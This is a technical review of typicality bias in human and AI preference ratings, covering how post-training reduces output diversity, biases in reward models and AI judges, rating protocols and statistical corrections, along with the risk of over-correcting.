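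The versions belong to three lines. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and were trained further on examples from more varied sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

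| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the longer lines, instruction tuning removed the most variety, although nobody compares answers at that stage. The Think models had little variety left to lose by preference training, so its small effect on them is weak evidence of what the same training would do to a more varied model. The Instruct models lost much more during preference training, and a typicality bias in the preference data could have contributed. But GPT models judged some of those pairs, so human raters can't be responsible for all of it.

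Ratings could also have contributed indirectly to the loss of diversity during instruction tuning. One of the two AI models that wrote the Think examples was DeepSeek-R1, whose training included reward models for general preferences. If those reward models favoured typical answers, the examples could have passed the preference on to Olmo. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to having only two sources. In support of this, the Instruct models regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity when they trained on more varied examples.

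Some of the lost diversity is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a test of short Python programs. On story writing, where no answer is wrong, the final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity. An AI judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

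The stories became more alike in content but not in wording. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A preference for predictable wording should have made the wording more alike too. The comparison isn't clean because base models often repeat themselves, which would lower their score for varied wording.

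The reinforcement-learning stage of the Think and Instruct lines used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the formula for γ doesn't apply to it. In theory, diversity should fall steadily under those conditions, but it rose slightly in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that diversity in the Think models had already reached a floor.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that instruction tuning had a larger effect than preference training, this time on how predictable stories were. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising after instruction tuning than before it, as measured by an unrelated base model. After preference training, they were 24.0% less surprising than before instruction tuning, so preference training had not made them more predictable by this measure. The pattern was the same for OLMo-2, with smaller changes.

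However, instruction tuning doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two answers from people match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. Before further training, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on questions from large opinion surveys. After enough training on people's real answers, all four were close to 1.

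On programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios before training ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Training then moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. The researchers also proved that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. A model that imitates a varied set of answers closely enough must therefore become varied itself, so the result depends on whose answers it imitates and how many it sees.

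Zhang and colleagues say typicality bias adds to other causes of lost diversity, though they also call it fundamental. Their remedy is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without changing the ratings. This shows that trained models can still produce varied answers, but the remedy could work just as well if the loss of diversity came from instruction tuning or random sampling.

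### Reward models may favour common words by themselves

A reward model could favour predictable text even if its raters didn't. It could pick up this preference from the language model it is built on, which contains a lot of information about which words are common. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) looked for signs of this by having ten reward models score single words as answers to a question. When the question asked for the best thing, all ten models gave higher scores to more frequent English words. Eight did so when it asked for the greatest thing, and seven when it asked for the worst.

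Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the results for "best" and "greatest". But that can't easily explain the result for "worst", where positive words should score badly. The paper suggests that the base models' probabilities may influence the rewards. Raters who like familiar words could also have caused the pattern. A preference among single words may not carry over to whole answers.

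*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers better evidence that a base model's biases carry over into the reward model, although it concerns values and not predictability. Reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differ in how highly they score words related to agency, such as achievement, and words related to communion, such as friendship. The base models' word probabilities show the same difference before any training on ratings. If value biases can carry over, the base model's estimates of how common a text is might too.

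In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour the styles of particular AI models. They took 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real users' requests. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more predictable each answer was to that model than to the other nine. They then compared these values with five reward models' scores for those answers.

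Some models' styles went with higher rewards and others with lower ones. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some of the ten styles. The researchers roughly estimate that, at that strength, a single model's style is associated with 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

These correlations don't show a general preference for predictable text, because the measure removes the predictability common to all ten models. They may also reflect quality, since a better model's style will go with better answers. But they mean that choosing "predictable" answers could have different effects depending on which model is used to measure predictability.

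Fein and colleagues reduced some other biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal state that corresponded to a feature such as length, and removing it. They argue that this wouldn't work for model styles, which are too closely tied to the content of answers. They also found that several recent reward models penalise long answers, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers had trained these models on data meant to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, so training can give a reward model a bias that its raters never had.

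### AI judges and text they find predictable

In Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, training on preferences barely changed how much AI judges favoured predictable text. When the researchers asked which story was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. If this training taught models to value predictable text, trained judges should have favoured it more than untrained ones.

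With stories on only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out a somewhat larger change. Their upper limit is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The 2.7-point limit is less than half the change that an α of 0.57 would imply, but it may be too low because there were so few prompts.

OLMo-2's base model was the only judge with a statistically distinguishable preference for predictable stories, and it had no training on ratings. This suggests that a language model can favour predictable text without learning this from raters. In the image study, a metric with no training on human ratings also favoured prototypical pictures.

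Training did give the judges other faults. When asked which of two stories was more creative, both model families increasingly favoured the longer one, and the order of the stories influenced their choice. Both base models could reliably tell a story from a scrambled copy of itself when asked which was more creative, but none of the trained models could. After instruction tuning, Zephyr called the scrambled copy more creative 87% of the time.

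Stronger evidence that judges favour predictable text comes from research on whether they prefer answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers to 194 requests. Every family judged every pairing in both orders. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. This figure doesn't simply reflect which family wrote best, because it compares how different judges treated the same answers.

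Judges also assigned much higher probabilities to their own family's answers. The average log-likelihood per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for the others, so each token was about twice as probable on average. Adding this difference to a regression that already controlled for estimated quality, style and length reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. More predictable answers tended to get more support from the judge.

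Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the favouritism. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when another variable is added, even one that has no causal role. A family's answers might also have qualities that its judge rewards and that make them easy to predict. The measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Predictability also had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of a judge's support by about 15%, compared with 42% in the matched HelpSteer pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because in 55% of cases a judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and the study counted those cases as ties.

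If AI judges do score predictable answers higher, the risk of bias is greatest when the judge and the model being trained belong to the same family. The judge would then reward answers to which the model already assigns high probability, even if no person had ever preferred them. The α term in Zhang and colleagues' formula describes a similar effect.

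## Rating protocols that could control for typicality

Reward models and AI judges may favour predictable text even when raters don't, so a better rating protocol could remove only the part of the bias that comes from people. Even a small bias is worth removing, because training amplifies it. With β at 0.1, a 52% preference for the more typical of two equally good answers more than doubles that answer's odds, and a 55% preference raises them about sevenfold.

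As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a rating protocol against typicality bias. Researchers have tested some protocols on length, formatting or general quality, and the case for the others comes from psychology.

### Scoring qualities separately

Raters can score an answer's correctness, clarity and originality before they give an overall verdict. Researchers can then check whether typicality still predicts the verdict after controlling for those scores. Zhang and colleagues did this with correctness alone, and using more scores would make it less likely that unmeasured differences in quality explain the result.

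People sometimes agree about the individual qualities of two texts but disagree about which text they prefer. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two short texts. All seven found one more hedged and the other more direct, but only five preferred the direct one. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often asking about each quality separately produces more agreement.

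Separate scores can also contain the bias they are meant to control for. Teachers marking essays are prone to a halo effect, in which their overall impression influences the mark for each criterion. A rater who enjoys a familiar joke may likewise score it higher for clarity. Asking for the separate scores first might help, because raters haven't yet committed to an overall verdict, but this is untested for typicality. The main drawback is that each extra score takes raters more time.

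### Rubrics and paired choice

A rubric divides the judgement further, into specific criteria that each add or subtract points. *JudgmentBench* compared rubrics with paired choice on 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged it, using a rubric for some tasks and choosing between pairs for others.

| | Rubric | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|
| How often judgements favoured the intended better output | 54.2% | 66.9% |
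| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 min | 1.9 min |

Paired choice was more accurate and took less than half the time. The rubrics did poorly partly because two outputs received equal points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. Different rubrics might have done better.

However, the output intended to be better was nearly always the longer one, so lawyers who just liked length would also have scored well at paired choice. Length and familiarity probably influence raters less when they answer a specific question, such as whether a memo mentions a filing deadline.

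Rubrics could introduce a typicality bias of their own, because the people who write them have to decide in advance what a good answer contains and are likely to think of the usual good answers. An unusual solution to a legal problem might then earn few points even if it works. It is also hard to say what the criteria for a joke about coffee would be.

### One answer at a time

Forster and colleagues found that ease affected liking only when people saw both easy and difficult drawings. Having raters score answers one at a time would not stop them from comparing answers, because the people in that experiment also saw the drawings one at a time and could compare each with those they remembered. To prevent comparison, a study would have to give some raters only typical answers and others only atypical ones.

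That would take many ratings, because people use rating scales very differently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 1,090 independent scores per group to detect a 3-point difference between two groups of raters with 80% power.

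Side-by-side comparison avoids this problem because the same rater judges both answers, but researchers still need to randomise which answer comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest asking people to rate some items twice, to find those on which they have no stable preference. A slight typicality bias could easily decide the outcome on such items.

Some projects combine paired choices with scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) estimates the quality of paintings mainly from experts' paired choices, and uses their median scores to place the results on a scale from 1 to 5. For AI answers, such scores would show whether a winning answer is good or only the better of two poor ones. They wouldn't remove a bias that affects both choices and scores.

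### Allowing ties

Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker among equally good answers. Raters who must pick a winner when they have no preference may pick whichever answer looks more typical. A "no difference" button lets them report a tie instead.

Developers then need a formula that includes ties. The Davidson model, which *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses for its paintings, extends the Bradley–Terry model:

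P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2)).

The extra term in the denominator represents a tie, and ν is larger when raters choose ties more often. When ν is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose 100 raters compare two equally good jokes. Sixty have no preference, 22 prefer the mugging joke and 18 prefer the espresso joke. If the 60 undecided raters have to choose and 36 of them pick the more familiar mugging joke, it wins by 58 votes to 42, which implies a difference in reward of 0.32. With a tie button, those 60 can record a tie, and the Davidson model estimates a difference of 0.20.

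The remaining 0.20 shows the limit of this method. A rater who likes the mugging joke because it is familiar feels a real preference and won't press the tie button. Some raters may press it to avoid deciding, which would hide real differences in quality.

Discarding the ties would waste useful information. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video, reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos sizeably different rewards. The paper's own reward model is trained with a formula that includes ties, which keeps those rewards close together. The same approach could train a reward model to give a stock joke and a fresh one similar rewards if raters had judged them equally good.

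### Rating sets of answers

Raters who choose between two jokes can't show that they want variety. They could instead compare two sets of five answers to the same request, and a set that repeats one joke five times would presumably lose. Alternatively, they could mark every good enough answer in a set without ranking them.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for data of the second kind. It teaches a model to prefer successful answers to failed ones, and sets a target probability for each successful answer rather than picking a winner among them. By default, the targets are the square roots of the successful answers' starting probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

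The five coffee jokes have starting probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and targets of 25%, 23%, 20%, 18% and 14%. Taking the square root narrows the gaps between their probabilities, whereas typicality bias would widen them.

In tests on two kinds of puzzle game and a simulated online shop, the method produced more successes and a wider range of successful strategies than the other training methods tested. The games and the shop scored success automatically, so no people rated the answers. For jokes, raters would have to decide what counts as good enough. They might accept stock jokes more readily than unusual ones, but how much they liked an accepted joke would no longer matter.

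The main drawback is the amount of reading. A rater who compares two sets of five reads ten answers to make one choice, which is reasonable for jokes but not for long reports.

### Expert raters and repeated exposure

Expert raters should need to guess less about facts, and trained writers judged clichéd AI fiction more harshly than general readers did. But experts can still respond to irrelevant features. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, yet length seems to have strongly influenced their choices.

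Experts are also expensive. *JudgmentBench* values the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and its other lawyers' time at $125. The whole dataset represents about $48,500 of their time, or roughly $16 per judgement. Experts may also be the wrong people to ask about matters of taste, because their preferences can differ from those of the assistant's users.

Limiting how many similar answers each person sees costs less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* limited most of its raters to three judgements per study for quality control. A similar limit would stop raters from growing fond or tired of a particular kind of joke during a session.

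The limit might not reduce typicality bias, because repetition can first increase liking and later reduce it. Raters who have just read 20 coffee jokes might prefer an unusual one, and a limit would then make the bias larger. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to read zero, five or 20 similar jokes before they choose. They would also have to decide which group best represents users, since some ask for one joke and others ask for one every day.

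### Why asking raters isn't enough

It would be much simpler to ask raters how much they value originality and adjust their ratings accordingly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test how well people's stated priorities match their ratings. Before their conversations, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. They then scored several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100.

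The researchers represented each quality with a measurable text feature, such as word variety for creativity. Participants who said they cared more about a quality gave hardly any extra credit for the matching feature, on average only 0.09 points more for each standard deviation in stated importance (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Length, which the survey did not cover, had a much larger effect. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote it.

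Participants may have known their own tastes better than this suggests, because most of the text features matched their impressions poorly. When the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model instead, stated priorities did predict ratings. People who valued creativity, for example, tended to rate models higher if others found them creative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave less credit for length.

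People can describe the qualities they like but seem less able to name the features of a text that influence them. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, so a rater might give factuality as the reason for a choice when length had created that impression. Familiar wording could have the same effect. The survey didn't ask about typicality, but these results are a good reason to measure its effect on choices directly.

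### Swapping which answer is more typical

To measure how much length contributed to its lawyers' choices, *JudgmentBench* reversed the length difference between the excellent and weaker outputs. The researchers kept each excellent output and had the same AI model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent output by as much as the first version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was about 1,300. The researchers accepted the first complete version within 5% of the target.

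Twelve of the lawyers then returned and made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time after the swap, compared with 70.3% in the original pairs.

The researchers split the original win rate with a simple model. Quality adds Q points to the excellent output's win rate both times. Length adds L points when that output is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter:

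before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

L is therefore half the drop, or 13.3 points, and Q is the average of the two win rates minus 50, or 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the excellent outputs' advantage was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q.

The same design could measure typicality bias. Researchers would start with pairs in which the better answer is also more typical, then replace the weaker answer with one that is equally weak but more typical than the better answer. If the better answer has a log-likelihood per token of −1.5 and the weaker one −2.0, the replacement should have about −1.0. All three answers should be similar in length.

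Suppose that raters choose the better answer 62% of the time before the swap and 54% of the time after it. The average is 58%, so quality contributes 8 points above the 50% expected by chance. The drop is 8 points, so typicality contributes half of that, or 4 points. If different raters judge the two versions, a study would need about 600 independent comparisons of each to detect such a drop with 80% power.

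This design is weak because a rewrite can change quality as well as typicality. Suppose more typical wording also makes the weaker answer clearer, and this alone lowers the better answer's win rate by 4 points. Then typicality contributes only 2 points, and quality contributed 10 before the swap. If clarity accounts for the whole 8-point drop, there is no typicality bias. *JudgmentBench* has the same problem, because its longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

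The simple model also assumes that an advantage in typicality helps as much as an equal disadvantage hurts. This may not hold for very predictable text, which people rated lower in older experiments with GPT-2. A typicality study should also use new raters to judge the second version. *JudgmentBench*'s lawyers had already read each excellent output once, and in a typicality study this would make the better answer more familiar.

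*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a method that reduces the error from comparing a rewritten answer with an original. An AI model first rewrites an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove that feature. Raters compare only the two rewrites, which share any general polish the model adds. This matters for typicality because a chat model's rewrites may be more predictable than the original, whatever its instructions. A separate group should still check that the two versions are equally good.

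### How many comparisons a test needs

Raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one more typical than the other, and researchers check whether raters choose the typical one more than half the time. The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest bias the study should be able to detect. The calculation assumes a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that a real bias of that size would produce a significant result four times out of five.

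| Typical answer's true win rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 57% | 400 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

The first row is roughly what the HelpSteer estimates predict. They imply a 59% win rate when the answers differ by one standard deviation in predictability, but the average difference within a pair is somewhat smaller.

"Independent" means that each comparison uses a new pair and a new rater. But raters usually judge several pairs each, and one person's choices tend to be similar. If every rater judges ten pairs and the correlation between their choices is 0.05, the study needs 45% more comparisons, or about 1,130 instead of 780. At one to ten dollars each, 780 comparisons would cost between $780 and $7,800, and 4,900 would cost up to $49,000. These amounts are modest for a company that trains chat assistants, but they exclude the cost of producing the pairs and checking their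 quality.

### Correcting the data after collection

Developers who already have biased ratings can try to correct for typicality during training. The simplest method is to include typicality as a covariate, a variable whose effect the analysis estimates separately. The reward model would learn a quality score plus α times each answer's log-likelihood, and developers would drop the log-likelihood term before using the model. Zhang and colleagues used such a covariate to estimate α, but they didn't train a corrected reward model.

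Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built a similar correction into direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on people's choices. Their formula gives each rater *k* a personal bias θ_k towards some feature *t*:

P(rater *k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(t_A − t_B)))).

In the main tests, *t* is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, but it can also be a continuous measure. If *t* were log-likelihood, θ_k would be a separate α for each rater. A choice that agrees with the rater's bias then influences training less, and a choice that goes against it influences training more.

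In one test, the researchers added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who were biased towards certain names. Ordinary training raised the share of women's names from about half to 96%, but with the correction it stayed between 49% and 55%. They then corrected for length using MultiPref, with 30,847 judgements by 227 real raters. Ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the correction removed about half of that increase. They also tested formatting, but not typicality.

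Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ, but not the size of a bias they all share. If every rater prefers stock jokes, the votes look the same whether stock jokes are better or everyone is biased towards them, so someone has to decide between these explanations on grounds outside the data. By default, their method keeps a feature such as stock jokes about as common as it was in the starting model. For typicality, this would preserve any narrowing that instruction tuning had already caused.

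They suggest a small set of judgements by unbiased raters could supply the missing number. For typicality, an experiment with pairs of equally good answers could also supply it, because it measures the average bias directly. A few hundred careful comparisons could then help correct a much larger dataset.

Developers can also add counterfactual pairs, which are invented comparisons that teach a reward model to ignore a feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one, so the reward model learned that the chosen answer was still better. The paper did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. After the extra training, reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

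Rewriting a rejected answer may accidentally improve it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore has an AI judge compare each rewritten answer with the chosen one, and keeps the pair only if the chosen answer is still better in substance. A version that tests for typicality would rewrite rejected answers in stock phrasing. The AI judge might favour predictable text, so people should check at least a sample of its judgments.

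Deleting the pairs that show a bias works less well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a reward model on deliberately skewed data, and the model preferred answers with bold text 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting the skewed pairs only partly reduced these preferences and made the model considerably worse at recognising good answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps all the pairs but changes how much weight each has in training.

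Another approach is to edit the finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's last layer to reduce the influence of features such as length, confidence and flattery. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points. The method needs examples of answers with more and less of each feature, and the paper does not list typicality among those features.

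### The risk of over-correction

Typical answers are often better, so a correction that is too strong removes credit for real quality and rewards answers for being odd. Suppose the true α is 0.3, the mugging joke is better than the espresso joke by 0.5, and its log-likelihood per token is higher by 1. Raters then give it an advantage of 0.8. If developers assume that α is 1, they subtract 1 from that advantage, which puts the espresso joke ahead by 0.2, and training would favour the worse joke.

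The danger is greatest for text that hardly resembles normal writing. With α at 0.57, the correction would give an answer with a log-likelihood per token of −6 2.6 more points of reward than one at −1.5, and the language model might learn to write nonsense to get this bonus. Developers could limit the risk by applying the correction only within the range of predictability that the experiments covered.

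Over-correction has already happened with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared three corrections on a benchmark with easy and hard pairs. In easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the worse answer does. The table shows how often one reward model picked the better answer.

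| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing internal units linked to style | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression on length reversed the bias, so the model became much more accurate when the better answer was plain and much less accurate when it was elaborate. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the change. The researchers' own method, editing the internal units, avoided the loss on elaborate answers but changed this model's accuracy very little.

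Correcting one feature can also increase the influence of another. Ferrara and colleagues tested an older length penalty at its published strength. The small model's answers shrank from 289 tokens in the starting model to 138, and 70% of them had formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary training. A typicality correction might similarly push a model towards rare words or strange punctuation, which lower a text's log-likelihood without making its ideas more original.

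Counterfactual pairs can have the same effect if they always present the feature as bad. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's. After training on such pairs, the preference was too weak, and the models' disagreement with human raters rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. For typicality, developers could balance the data with pairs in which the more typical answer is better and pairs in which the two are equally good.

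Researchers could also test a corrected reward model separately on pairs in which the better answer is more typical and pairs in which it is less typical. Remaining bias towards typical answers would lower accuracy on the second set, and over-correction would lower it on the first. The labels would have to come from factual checks or carefully controlled judgements, because ordinary ratings may contain the bias that the correction is meant to remove.
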